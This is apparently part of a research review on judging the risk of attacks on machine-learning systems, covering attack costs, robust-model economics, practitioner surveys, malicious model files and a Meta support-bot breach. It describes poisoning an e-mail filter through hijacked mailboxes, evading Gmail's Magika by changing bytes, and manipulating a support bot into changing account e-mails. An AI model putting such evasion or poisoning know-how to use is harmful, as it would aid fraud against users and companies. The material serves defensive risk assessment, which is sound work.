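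Researchers often measure the cost of an attack by the number of queries to the model, which can mislead. In a 2021 contest to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors, the winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed entrant 608. But the winners were two people who finished on day 42, while the third-placed entrant worked alone and finished on day 12. The dates exaggerate the winners' effort because they waited to see how others did, but their method required extensive expertise in web pages. Apruzzese and colleagues also report in their talk slides that only three of the 88 research papers they reviewed gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human effort. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) likewise begin *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* with the complaint that the threats studied in academic research do not always match practice.

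Apruzzese and colleagues recommend first comparing the attacker's likely gain with the cost of the attack to judge how likely the attack is. The company then combines that likelihood with the damage to determine the risk, and compares the risk with the price of a countermeasure. An attacker's skill matters only because it affects the cost of a particular route. This seems better than the HRM formula, which multiplies every risk by the same attacker score. For example, a patient fraudster with no programming skill is a serious threat to a filter that learns from releases, but hardly any threat to one that only an engineer can retrain.

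### When a robust model is worth its price

Raff, Benaroch and Farris apply similar reasoning to a company's budget in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (first version June 2023, conference version 2025). Training a robust model, one that an adversary cannot easily fool, can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as training an ordinary model, and the robust model usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs.

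They work out how much accuracy a company could give up and still break even. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by making the model robust. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and their equation has the robust model misjudge attacks as often as other inputs. If a successful attack costs the same as an ordinary error, the break-even point is:

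z = A × p

If a model is 95 per cent accurate and 1 per cent of its inputs are attacks, z is 0.95 percentage points. The robust model must therefore be at least 94.05 per cent accurate, before counting the extra cost of training.

The result changes a great deal if attacks cost more than ordinary errors. If a successful attack costs k times as much, their equation gives:

z = (k × p × A) / (1 − p + k × p)

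Raff and colleagues' formula for unequal costs contains a misprint. If a successful attack costs 10 times as much as an ordinary error (k = 10), the robust model needs to be only about 86 per cent accurate, and if it costs 100 times as much, about 47 per cent. A paid false invoice could easily cost a hundred times as much as a misfiled newsletter. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the costs may differ by orders of magnitude, so their advice against robust models depends mostly on attacks being rare and on cheaper defences being available.

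To make that case they review eight incidents and demonstrations, mostly from MITRE's catalogue:

| Case | What happened | Response they favour |
|---|---|---|
| Cylance antivirus | Text from the product's own whitelist made malware look harmless | A robust model |
| Translation service | Researchers copied a model by querying it | None, since a full copy would mean repeating the attack for over 5,000 language pairs |
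| Face-recognition company | A misconfigured web service exposed code and training data | Offline storage and shorter answers to queries, with a robust model as a second defence |
| Patch on a hat | A printed pattern defeated face recognition | Cropping the image or varying the threshold |
| Proofpoint's spam filter | Researchers copied the model with the help of data in e-mails, then evaded the original | None, since other layers still worked |
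| Chinese tax office | Fraudsters passed a face check with stolen photos and deepfakes, and took $77 million | Registration in person and a cryptographic key |
| Bing | Google accused Microsoft of copying its search results | None |
| Speaker verification | A sound played during speech fooled the system | Accepting calls only from registered devices |

The tax fraud is the best evidence for their view because the thieves were real, the loss was large and the remedy involved no machine learning. The Proofpoint verdict is weaker evidence because it relies on the vendor's own response to the disclosure.

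Their treatment of poisoning is less convincing. They put its probability at about zero for an average company, and report finding no case in which an attacker with limited knowledge poisoned a model. But they had excluded attacks that relied on human effort alone, and so left out Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to write racist messages in 2016 without needing to know anything about the model. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes one kind of poisoning, polluting the training data to shift the boundary a model learns, as the most common type observed. The 2025 version adds that its ratings apply to a generic company, and that a rare attack may be realistic for a particular one. A company that trains its filter on whatever employees release should take that exception seriously.

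Raff and colleagues recommend robust models where attackers can take the product apart, as with antivirus software, or may already have stolen the model or its data. They also give a three-part strategy to governments and their suppliers, providers in a machine-learning supply chain, and organisations such as banks where a successful attack pays very well:

1. Catalogue the models in use, the plausible attacks on each, and the circumstances in which they could happen.
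2. Make the highest-risk models more robust, using knowledge of the specific problem to keep the cost down.
3. Reduce the risk outside the model, for example by having someone review the incoming data and each update before release.

The third step is usually the cheapest, so most companies should probably take it before the second. Other companies should still include robustness in their long-term plans, because as they close the easier routes of attack, the model itself eventually becomes the easiest target.

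### A cheaper attack on Gmail

That had already happened in one part of Gmail by October 2025, when Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) published an attack on its malware scanning in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*. Gmail uses a model called Magika to identify an attachment's file type and send it to the right specialised scanner. Hiding malware from the specialised scanner is laborious. The researchers instead changed 13 bytes of a file, which made Magika misidentify it in 90 per cent of cases and send it to the wrong scanner. They were able to use gradients because Google had published the model it ran in production.

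Google then deployed a hardened version. A well-resourced attacker who changes 50 bytes succeeds against it only 20 per cent of the time. The attack shows that the model can be the easiest target. It does not contradict the claim that criminals rarely compute gradients, because Nasr and colleagues carried it out as a test with Gmail's permission. An assessor who had first asked who could obtain a copy of Magika would have found the problem.

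The older view still has support where attackers lack such access. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats it for network intrusion detection, where outsiders can neither see the model nor query it freely. But estimates of attack cost go out of date. In 2022, Sophos's head of AI told Apruzzese's circle of researchers on Twitter that engineering the tools was the expensive part of an evasion attack. Language models that write code have since made this engineering cheaper, so a company should not reuse a 2022 cost estimate.

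### How many mailboxes poisoning would take

Limits on access raise an attacker's costs even when they do not stop every attack. In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) attacked an image classifier 100 times and succeeded every time. They then added a detector that raised an alarm when a user sent several nearly identical queries. It caught 93 of 100 attacks on a hardened classifier. When attackers sent 35 rounds of innocent queries between probes, successes rose from 7 to 25. Eykholt and colleagues point out that attackers could also spread queries over many accounts, so the cost of an account matters.

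The same is true of the e-mail filter. The following numbers are invented. The company has 500 employees, who can each report mail or release it from quarantine. The filter learns to trust a new supplier once the week's training data contain 40 releases of its mail. Hijacking a mailbox costs the fraudsters €300, and there is a 10 per cent chance that someone discovers the hijacking before Monday, which would end the attack. The fraudsters gain €10,000 on average if the filter comes to trust their fake supplier.

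Without a limit, one mailbox can make all 40 releases. If the company counts only a fixed number of releases per mailbox, the calculation is:

mailboxes needed = 40 / limit

expected profit = €10,000 × 0.9^(mailboxes needed) − cost of the mailboxes

| Releases counted per mailbox | Mailboxes needed | Chance of no discovery | Profit at €300 per mailbox | Profit if each mailbox after the first costs €30 |
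|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1 | 90% | €8,700 | €8,700 |
| 5 | 8 | 43% | €1,905 | €3,795 |
| 2 | 20 | 12% | −€4,784 | €346 |
| 1 | 40 | 1.5% | −€11,852 | −€1,322 |

The last column is there because one good phishing message may capture many mailboxes at once.

Fraudsters with a hijacked mailbox can more easily send the false invoice straight to the accounts department from a colleague's address. If that works three times in ten, the expected profit is 0.3 × €10,000 − €300 = €2,700. At €300 per mailbox, a limit of five already makes poisoning the worse choice, and a stricter limit would give the company no further protection against these fraudsters. If extra mailboxes are cheap, the company needs a stricter limit, and a limit of two would be enough.

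The limit does not stop invoice fraud in either case. If the accounts department phoned every new supplier before paying, and this cut the average takings to €1,000, poisoning without any limit would earn €600 and the direct route would earn nothing. Those phone calls might well be the best protection against poisoning, although they have nothing to do with the filter.

The limit has to cover a sender's whole history. If it reset every Monday while the filter retained what it had learned, one fraudster could make five releases a week for eight weeks. The limit should restrict only what the filter learns, not how much employees can report. In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues studied ten months of phishing emails that had passed every security layer at five companies and that only the recipients had noticed. A company that discouraged such reports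 would lose its last defence against these emails.

A limit on reports per mailbox does nothing against spam stuffed with ordinary words, as in the 2008 attack, because forty honest employees would each report one message and stay within the limit. How much harm this does depends on the filter. In *Explaining Vulnerabilities to Adversarial Machine Learning through Visual Analytics* (2019), a poisoning attack on a simple filter increased the number of missed spam messages from 16 to 30. In *SpamDam* (2024), untargeted poisoning with false spam reports reduced the share of spam caught by a text-message detector by at most 1.6 percentage points. The company would have to test its own filter to know which result is closer.

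### Designs that depend less on the operator

Limiting access is one way to make security depend less on any single operator. *Enforcing Bulk Mail Classification*, an early anti-spam design, let people complain only about mail they had received and made repeated complaints about the same message easy to block. The filter could apply the same rule to releases.

Another measure is to make the system safe by default, when nobody intervenes. At present, a released message enters the training data unless somebody objects, so if a tired engineer skips the Monday check, the filter learns to trust the fake supplier. Under a safe default, the employee would still get the message, but the filter would learn nothing from a new sender until an engineer approved that sender. A skipped check would then leave the fake supplier untrusted. However, the filter would take longer to learn about real new suppliers,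 which would annoy the people waiting for their invoices.

Reversible updates, already among the STPA-Sec constraints, serve the same purpose. If the company keeps earlier versions of both the filter and its training data, an engineer who misses an attack can undo the damage later, but only if someone discovers the attack and knows which version was still sound.

Raff and colleagues also suggest signing each message and its label cryptographically, so that any later alteration is detectable. This would protect stored training data, but a release from a hijacked mailbox would carry a valid signature. They also suggest auditing a random sample. If the company received 4,000 releases a week and 40 were fraudulent, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of the 40 about 96 per cent of the time, though the auditor would still have to recognise it.

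### The people who set the limits

Critics can object that people choose, configure and maintain all these limits, so the human factor only moves from the quarantine screen to the settings page. A mistake there may do more harm than wrongly releasing one message, because a wrong limit affects every message until somebody notices. The face-recognition leak, for example, began with a misconfigured service, and Google put Magika into Gmail although the tool's developers had said openly that it was not built to resist attacks.

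Defenders of the exposure-first view can reply that a few design decisions are much easier to review than thousands of daily ones. The company handles 4,000 releases a week, or 208,000 a year, and checking each for one minute would take almost 3,500 hours. If the filter's exposure depends on five settings, two people could spend a full working day reviewing each setting, for 80 hours of work in total. They could do this without a deadline or interruptions from phone calls, and test each setting on a copy of the filter before relying on it.

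The reply is convincing only if the review happens and the settings stay as the reviewers set them. During a phishing wave, a manager might raise the limit for one department and forget to lower it again. The company could make such exceptions expire automatically and rerun the test with planted releases whenever someone changes a setting. It should also choose a reviewer who did not design the limits, since engineers who are sure they would notice an attack are likely to be just as sure of their own settings.

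## Do the people who build and run these systems misjudge the risk?

A survey that measures only how worried engineers are about poisoning cannot show whether they misjudge the risk. Suppose two engineers both give poisoning the lowest threat rating, 1 out of 5. One trains a spam filter only on messages that the engineering team has labelled, so the rating is reasonable. The other works on the company's e-mail filter, which learns from whatever messages employees release, and has underestimated the risk.

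If low concern is mostly a mistake, companies need to correct it through training, scored forecasts or a person whose job is to think about attacks. If it mostly reflects low exposure, these engineers already apply the exposure-first view informally, and a campaign to worry them would make their ratings less accurate. To find out which is true, researchers need to know what people believe, what attackers can reach and what they have done, but most studies have collected data mainly on beliefs.

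### What practitioners knew in the early surveys

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, interviewed the developer in charge of the models and the person responsible for security at each of 28 organisations. Three organisations said they secured their machine-learning systems and 22 said they did not. The other three, all government bodies, gave no satisfactory answer. The paper also says that 25 of the 28 lacked the right tools, which seems to include those three. Only five organisations had a working knowledge of the attacks, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst worried about phishing and malware and thought attacks on models looked "futuristic".

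When the interviewers asked which attack would do the most harm, ten respondents chose poisoning, six chose model theft and only two chose evasion, although spammers had been evading filters for years. Kumar and colleagues suspect that poisoning came first because people remembered Tay, Microsoft's Twitter chatbot. That would be availability bias, although companies whose systems learn from users have good reason to worry about a similar attack.

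Many security analysts assumed that popular machine-learning libraries already resisted these attacks because large companies had published the libraries. This was wrong, however exposed the analysts' organisations were. The average company was probably no better informed, since most of the organisations in the sample worked in security-sensitive fields such as finance and health care, and none were start-ups.

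Boenisch, Battis and colleagues (2021), in *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems*, surveyed 83 practitioners online between July and October 2020. The survey briefly explained four attacks so that respondents could recognise them without knowing their names. Twenty-four per cent had still never heard of any of them. Sixty-five per cent called securing their models important or very important, but they knew hardly more about it than the others (the correlation was 0.07).

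Boenisch and colleagues also scored each participant's awareness from 0, for the least aware in the sample, to 1, for the most aware. The median was 0.39, and they describe awareness as relatively low. But the scores only compare people within the sample, so the median cannot show whether participants knew enough, and the 24 per cent figure is more informative.

The paper's title quotes a participant who then explained that the systems were mainly for research, not production. Not thinking about attackers may have been sensible if no outsider could reach the systems.

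Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2021) looked more closely at people's reasons in *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*. They interviewed 15 people at European companies with fewer than 200 employees and had them draw their systems and mark where someone might attack. Five did not mention attacks on machine learning until the interviewers raised the subject. Seven doubted that real attackers had the motive or the ability, and four thought someone else, such as a client or another team, was responsible.

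Some of these doubts may have been justified. One participant in medicine could not see what anyone would gain by fooling the model. Other participants misunderstood how the attacks work. One thought a poisoner would have to get through Google's cloud infrastructure, when an attacker could have uploaded data as a user. Another thought membership inference meant breaking into the company's computers, the same mistake one of Mink's participants made about evasion.

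Several participants, however, may have been better protected than they thought. They had people checking the data or the model's output, or retrained their models to improve quality, without realising that these practices could make an attack harder.

One participant from a cybersecurity company had seen many criminals exploit gaps in AI systems or the processes around them, probably without ever having heard of adversarial machine learning. The participant called this semi-automated fraud.

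### What the 16 per cent figure counts

A year later came a larger survey. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners whether they had ever experienced a circumvention of their AI-based workflows, products or systems. Twenty-four said yes, which is 17.3 per cent. In their discussion, Grosse and colleagues call this "16% exposure", which a reader could easily take for the share of organisations that have suffered an attack on a model. The participants' descriptions do not support that reading:

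| What the participant described | Reports |
|---|---|
| An attack on machine learning | 5 |
| A data breach | 6 |
| Another security incident, such as a botnet or stolen computing power | 4 |
| Nothing, or too little to tell | 9 |

The five attacks amount to 3.6 per cent of the sample, and some may not have been attacks. Two were image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles that may not have been caused deliberately, and a third report gave almost no detail. The two clearest cases were job seekers who spammed a system to improve their chances, and workers who feared automation and stalled or sabotaged the labelling of training data. Depending on the definition, between 1.4 and 17.3 per cent of participants had experienced an attack.

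The lower figures may also leave out some attacks. In answer to another question, one participant described users who tried different comments to learn what set off the company's spam and abuse filters, then shared the results. Such probing is a natural first step towards evasion, but it is not among the five.

About half the participants (49.6 per cent) thought an attack in the next 12 months was unlikely, and 17.2 per cent thought one was likely. The closeness of that second figure to the 17.3 per cent who reported a circumvention does not show that participants judged the risk well, because the reports could cover any period and the people who expected an attack may not be the ones who had experienced one.

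Participants who dismissed an attack mostly argued that their systems were not exposed to it. On poisoning, they said in 14 answers that outsiders could not reach the training data, in nine that the attack did not fit the way the company used its model, and in eight that no attacker would bother. They gave similar reasons for dismissing evasion, but in five answers they cited the quality of the training data, which does not stop an attacker from altering an input later.

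Grosse and colleagues also included an attack they had made up, in which a pattern in the training data deletes the finished model. Participants rated it less relevant than the real attacks, but some were still highly concerned about it, so people who don't understand the attacks can evidently worry too much as well as too little.

### How much outsiders could reach

Whether outsiders really lack access is a question of fact. Grosse and colleagues investigated it in a second survey, of 271 practitioners, between April and July 2023. They asked which parts of a system a third party could see or change, and compared the answers with what each attack requires:

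| Attack | Access an outsider needs | Respondents whose systems allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | The training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor (poisoning that a chosen input later triggers) | The training data and the inputs | 4.7% |
| Evasion with full knowledge of the model | The model and the inputs | 4.1% |
| Evasion without the model | The inputs | 34.6% |
| Model extraction | The inputs and outputs | 35.3% |
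| Membership inference | The inputs and outputs | 37.3% |

The percentages are of all respondents, including those who skipped a question, so the true shares may be somewhat higher. Grosse and colleagues suggest that the small number of vulnerable systems may help explain why researchers have found so few incidents. If so, low concern was partly justified, above all for poisoning. Most of the poisoning papers they checked assumed that an attacker could alter 10 to 30 per cent of the training data, which few companies in the survey allowed.

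The same argument is much weaker for evasion and extraction, which were possible against about a third of the systems. An average over all systems also understates the risk to those that are open to attack, so an engineer with a public-facing model who relied on it would be too optimistic. Suppose the same 34.6 per cent of the 139 participants in the 2022 survey had systems open to evasion. The three reported evasion cases would then be 6 per cent of that group of about 48 people, compared with 2 per cent of the whole sample.

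The poisoning figure has a different weakness. Grosse and colleagues treated access by employees and clients separately from access by third parties. The two engineers at the e-mail company could truthfully have answered that no third party had access to their training data, even though outsiders can influence it through employees' reports and hijacked mailboxes. The survey would then have counted their filter among the 71.6 per cent of systems with closed training data.

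Other systems in that group may also have been less closed than they looked. About 17 per cent of the respondents with closed training data had collected more than half of it from public sources, where an attacker could have altered it. Of all respondents, 48 per cent took a model that someone else had trained and adapted it to their own data, which gives attackers another way to reach the system.

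### Shared models and the word "safe"

A file containing a trained model can also contain code that runs on the computer that loads it. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) studies both how safe practitioners feel when they load such files and how safe they actually are.

Their survey had 53 participants with experience of sharing or loading models. Without revealing that the study was about security, the researchers showed them short programs that load a model in Keras or PyTorch, two popular toolkits, with a protective setting switched off or on. Participants rated their comfort from 1 to 10 and gave reasons for any unease:

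| Program | Average comfort | Worried about malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, "safe mode" off | 4.5 | 44 of 53 |
| Keras, "safe mode" on | 7.8 | 8 of 53 |
| PyTorch, whole model | 5.9 | 28 of 53 |
| PyTorch, weights only | 7.0 | 13 of 53 |

The researchers also asked about hubs such as Hugging Face, a model-sharing website that scans uploaded files. Thirty-nine of the 53 participants said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from such a hub.

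To measure the protection, Digregorio and colleagues looked for security flaws in Keras and Skops, another tool for saving and sharing models. They found six new ones, and each let a malicious file run any code its maker chose. Several weeks after the flaws became public, and with Hugging Face's permission, they uploaded an exploit for each. The hub labelled three "Unsafe" and two "Safe", and left the sixth unlabelled because one scanner never finished. The two "Safe" files were in the Skops format, which none of the scanners supported. The hub also labelled some harmless Keras models "Unsafe".

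The 39 participants were not necessarily wrong, since a scan that catches some malicious files is better than none. Three out of six is also not a general detection rate, because these exploits were new and most malicious files probably use older techniques. But it would be a mistake to treat "Safe" as the result of a successful check when no scanner could read the format.

The answers about Keras are stronger evidence of misplaced trust. With "safe mode" on, 45 of the 53 participants expressed no worry about malicious code, yet three of the six flaws got around that setting. Keras's developers have since fixed all three. Participants could not have known about undiscovered flaws, but they could have doubted that a setting called "safe mode" guarantees safety. When the researchers disclosed the flaws, Google's security team told them that it does not regard safe mode as a security boundary.

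### Whether knowledge improves the judgement

Eight of the 53 people in the sample still worried with "safe mode" on, and they were right to. They included four of the nine cybersecurity specialists but only four of the other 44 people, though these numbers are small.

Most other studies show only that informed people worry more. In the 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues, the 40 participants who said they knew about attacks on machine learning were more concerned about the real attacks than the other 99 and had more defences in place, but they did not report significantly more circumventions. Perhaps they saw dangers that the others missed, or perhaps people who study attacks come to overrate them. Worry may also have led some of them to study the subject.

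In 2026, Kakkad and colleagues published a survey that linked a security background to concern. They had recruited some of their 12 participants at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and the rest through a university's alumni network. People who attend a security conference have probably thought about attacks more than most. One of the six results, for education in privacy (p = 0.001), would remain significant after correction for multiple tests, but the two security results would not.

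Even that result depends on very few answers. Suppose seven of 12 people have had security training, and all seven are worried, along with one of the other five. Fisher's exact test, which Kakkad and colleagues used, gives a p-value of 0.01. If one trained person changes their answer, the p-value rises to 0.07, above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The survey is a reason to run a larger one, but it cannot show whether training would improve a company's ratings.

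In the 2023 survey by Grosse and colleagues, respondents who knew more about AI security did not give outsiders significantly less access to their data or models, which is a reason to doubt that low exposure comes from good judgement. The test was strict and could have missed a weak link, and many respondents probably did not decide who had access. Still, exposure may well depend more on the business than on anyone's caution. A model that forecasts sales for head office has no public users, whether or not its makers have heard of evasion. If they later put the same model on a public website, a low risk rating that had been right by luck would become wrong, and they might not notice.

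### The Meta support bot

Language models have since made that kind of change common. In March 2026 Meta announced an AI assistant to help Facebook and Instagram users with account problems. *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that attackers used a VPN to appear to be in the account owner's region, then asked the bot to change the account's e-mail address. They could then take over the account using a password reset link sent to the new address.

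Meta later confirmed that attackers had potentially compromised 20,225 Instagram accounts, according to Tech Times' *Meta AI Support Breach* (2026). Tech Times reports that the system skipped the e-mail check for six weeks, while Whittaker's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (2026) describes months of abuse. Whittaker, who saw Meta's breach notice, also reports that the trick worked on accounts without two-factor authentication, whereas Tangermann's earlier article says attackers completed that step with the new address.

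The bot could send a reset link without checking that the address belonged to the account's owner, so the attackers needed no knowledge of machine learning. They did not poison the model or disguise an input, and as the bot's users they did not have to hide instructions in someone else's text. A security engineer would call the missing check a failure of access control, and a human support agent with the same powers and no such check could have made the same mistake.

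Bieringer and colleagues noticed that practitioners confuse attacks on machine learning with ordinary security problems. This confusion is harmful when it leads someone to protect the server but neglect the training data. With a tool like Meta's bot, however, an assessor has to consider both kinds of problem together, because the danger comes from what a model that can be manipulated has permission to do.

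The surveys provide little evidence about such tools. Grosse and colleagues did not send their 2023 questionnaire to people who worked only with products such as ChatGPT, and a public support bot takes questions from anyone by design. One breach also cannot show how often such attacks succeed, or whether anyone at Meta had rated the risk before launch. It does show that one missing check can expose thousands of people to attackers with no special skill.

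The e-mail company could run into the same problem. If it let a language model reset mailbox passwords, and the model did not check who was asking, fraudsters might no longer have to pay €300 for each mailbox they hijacked. A limit on releases per mailbox would then deter them much less.

### Which attacks people misjudge

The evidence does not support telling every company to worry more. Practitioners who feared poisoning most were probably too worried if outsiders had no way to influence their training data, and few systems in the 2023 survey gave outsiders direct access. When a model learns from its users, as the company's e-mail filter does, engineers are more likely to underestimate the risk of poisoning than to overestimate it, because they think of access as a login to the server.

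Practitioners can reasonably give little weight to elaborate mathematical evasion attacks on a model that outsiders cannot inspect. They are more likely to underrate simple trial and error against a model that the public can query, especially if they have never checked their logs for it. Far less is known about extraction and membership inference. Many systems allow the queries these attacks need, but hardly anyone in these studies described a real case, and the attacks may leave no trace that a company would recognise.

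The best evidence of underestimated risk is for shared models, because Digregorio and colleagues tested both the protection and people's belief in it. Language-model tools with permission to act may be an even greater concern, but the evidence so far is an incident rather than a comparison of people's risk ratings with the facts.

### Incident data that would settle it

A better study would compare companies with the same exposure whose staff gave different ratings of how likely an attack was. If the companies whose staff thought an attack unlikely later faced as many attempts as the others, that confidence was unfounded. Researchers would have to count attempts as well as successes, because companies whose staff expect attacks may install more defences and so suffer fewer successful ones.

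Such a study would have to be large. If 2 per cent of the confident companies and 6 per cent of the worried ones faced an attack in a year, researchers would need about 380 companies in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The 2023 survey, the largest discussed here, had 271 participants and did not follow them over time.

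The researchers would also have to estimate how many attacks the companies miss. Each company could plant harmless test attacks and count how many its staff discover. If the e-mail company's analyst found one in five planted campaigns, the researchers could estimate that there were about five real campaigns for every one the analyst found, provided the real ones were as easy to spot as the planted ones.

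Alerts from automated scanners cannot be used to count attacks. Digregorio and colleagues note that by April 2025 Protect AI, one of the companies that scan files for Hugging Face, had reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. But when they tested the same scanner, it flagged harmless models and missed malicious ones.

Finally, each record should describe how the attacker got in and what the system had permission to do, and leave classifying the incident for later. One researcher might count the Meta breach as a single failure of access control and another as 20,225 attacks on an AI system. With those details, both could still use the case to check whether companies with similar bots had rated the risk correctly.

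## Do personal profiles predict security judgement?

An assessor can use a profile of an engineer or analyst only if it is reliable and predictive. A reliable profile would give the same person about the same score next month, and it is also predictive if people with higher scores do better at their work, such as noticing that three accounts keep releasing mail from an unknown supplier. AI_TAF depends on both, because it moves a risk by a whole level based on a team's score.

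Little research has tested whether personal profiles predict the security judgement of people who protect machine-learning models. The closest evidence comes from studies of people who rate ordinary software weaknesses, phishing studies, and experiments in which skilled attackers broke into a simulated company.

### Ratings that changed after nine months

*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 196 people who use CVSS at work, each of whom scored four weaknesses. Participants had used CVSS for an average of six and a half years. About 70 per cent said that attackers would exploit a flaw in Google Chrome over a network, and 30 per cent said locally. Participants also split about 60 to 40 on the scope metric, which records whether the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component, for every weakness examined.

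Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of the same weaknesses again, and 68 per cent of them changed the severity level of at least one. They changed 51 of the 118 ratings (43 per cent), raising 27 and lowering 24.

These figures suggest that the inconsistency was spread across participants rather than caused by a few careless people. If everyone had been equally likely to change a rating, about 68 per cent would have changed at least one, which matches the actual result. If a few careless people had been responsible, they would have tended to change both ratings while the others changed neither. The sample is too small to rule out modest differences between people. Wunder and colleagues also chose weaknesses that were hard to score, so everyday ratings are probably more consistent.

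They then tested whether ten factors, including experience, working habits and attitudes, explained who gave the right answers according to the official CVSS documentation. Together the factors explained 11.8 per cent of the variation, or 6.5 per cent after adjusting for the number of factors. Neither years of using CVSS nor how well participants thought they knew the documentation made a difference. Participants who consulted the documentation while scoring did better. The best predictor was a quiz on seven cases from the documentation, but a relationship was to be expected because the quiz and the main task both measured agreement with the same documents.

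Each participant's result also depended on only five answers. In one of the two groups, all five questions had two options, so guessing would give 2.5 correct answers on average. Participants in that group averaged 2.7, so they showed little skill that a profile could predict.

### Students and professionals

Allodi and colleagues (2018), in *The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments*, found clearer differences between people. They compared 35 computer science students without security training, 19 security students and 19 security professionals. After the same introductory seminar, everyone had 90 minutes to score 30 weaknesses, and the researchers compared the answers with those of the group that develops CVSS. Two of the metrics offer only two options, so guessing would produce 50 per cent errors:

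| Metric | Computer science students | Security students | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack complexity | 47% wrong | 35% wrong | 35% wrong |
| User interaction | 45% wrong | 45% wrong | 28% wrong |

Security knowledge clearly helped, but the professionals were significantly better than the security students on only one of the seven metrics, user interaction. A model based on group, confidence and type of weakness explained 4 to 13 per cent of the variation in errors, depending on the metric.

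Professionals who knew attack techniques had almost 60 per cent lower odds of misjudging how an attack would reach the system or how complex it would be. Allodi and colleagues conclude that a person's mix of skills matters more than formal education or years in the job. That conclusion needs testing on a larger group, because it is based on the 13 professionals who filled in a questionnaire about their skills. Even among them, each extra year of experience reduced errors on two metrics by roughly 20 per cent.

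The two studies are compatible. Allodi and colleagues compared people with hardly any security training to people with a good deal of it, and left out the scope metric because even its designers disagreed about it. Wunder's participants all used CVSS at work and were asked about points that experienced users already disputed. Some knowledge is much better than none, but once everyone has the basics, unclear questions may cause more disagreement than the remaining differences in skill.

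Neither study measured personality, and both counted an answer as right if it matched the official one, whether or not attackers ever exploited the weakness. For the e-mail filter, the company could use the first finding by checking whether the analyst understands how a release changes the training data. The second finding is a reason to define "vulnerability 4" before anybody scores the analyst.

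### Personality and attitude scales

Most research on personality and security uses the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. According to *Routing Cybersecurity Awareness Training by FFM Personality Trait* (2026), their correlations with security behaviour are typically between 0.1 and 0.3. If conscientiousness and careful behaviour had a correlation of 0.2, about 56 in 100 people of above-average conscientiousness would also be more careful than average, compared with 50 if there were no link and about 60 if the correlation were 0.3. A difference like this might matter when planning training for 10,000 employees, but it is weak evidence about any one analyst's judgement.

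Findings conflict even on the direction of some effects. Several studies link low conscientiousness to risky behaviour, but *It's the deceiver and the receiver* cites one in which conscientious people were more likely to fall for phishing. The paper also describes a more thorough test in which 58 people judged 50 e-mails. Correlations between personality and susceptibility ranged from −0.11 to 0.18, and most were not significant, although a study of 58 people can reliably detect only much stronger correlations.

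Measures closer to the behaviour predict it better than broad personality traits do. In *Taking Risks With Cybersecurity*, the Big Five personality traits explained 6 per cent of the variation in risky security behaviour, and two measures of risk-taking explained another 23 per cent. Once the researchers included risk-taking, conscientiousness was no longer a significant predictor. But the participants reported their own behaviour, and people who admit to taking risks in general are probably also more willing to admit to reusing a password. *Susceptibility and resilience to cyber threat* warns that research based on self-reports may overestimate how well personality predicts behaviour.

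Two widely used questionnaires are specifically about security. The Human Aspects of Information Security Questionnaire (HAIS-Q) covers employees' knowledge, attitudes and self-reported behaviour. *The Human Aspects of Information Security Questionnaire (HAIS-Q)* (2017) reports that, among 112 students who completed the questionnaire, those with higher scores did better in a laboratory phishing experiment. The Security Behavior Intentions Scale (SeBIS) covers what people intend to do. In *Behavior ever follows intention?*, Egelman, Harbach and Peer ran three experiments on SeBIS and found, for example, that people with high awareness scores were more likely to recognise a phishing website.

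The evidence for SeBIS is better than for most profiles because researchers compared people's answers with their actions. Still, records of what people do online predict their exposure to malicious websites more accurately than their SeBIS answers do. The tests also concern ordinary computer users, and recognising a fake login page is a different skill from noticing that a filter has learned to classify a fake supplier as legitimate.

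Redmiles, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Asking for a Friend*, list well-known weaknesses of self-reports, including poor memory, trouble predicting one's own behaviour, and a tendency to adapt answers to whoever might read them. *MORPHEUS* (2025), an overview of human factors in cybersecurity, adds that the most overconfident users are often the least skilled. If that also holds for engineers, self-rated profiles will be most misleading for the teams that most need help.

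### What trustSense measures

trustSense is the web tool that supplies AI_TAF with its team scores. Kioskli and colleagues provide four questionnaires. One is for the technical teams that build AI systems, one for people who use AI in their work, such as doctors, and one for cybersecurity defenders. Investigators use the fourth to profile attackers, based on evidence from real or simulated incidents.

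The three team questionnaires share twelve dimensions. Six match the themes of AI_TAF's maturity score, such as threat awareness and resilience. The other six are integrity, problem-solving, access to resources, adherence to policies, motivation, and openness to interventions such as outside feedback. The questions on a thirteenth dimension, technical proficiency, depend on the team's role. For example, defenders answer questions about detecting incidents, and users about recognising bias in a system's output.

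Fotis, Kioskli and Seralidou (2025), in *Charting Trustworthiness*, print the 24 trustSense statements for technical teams. They first showed 35 partners in their research project a questionnaire about individual traits. The partners pointed out that some employers already select and train their staff carefully, and that a team-level measure might be more useful there. The researchers then rewrote the questionnaire. Respondents now rate their agreement, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with statements such as whether their team routinely looks for AI threats or shares what it learns. trustSense therefore measures working practices more than personality, and the research on the Big Five does little to support or undermine it.

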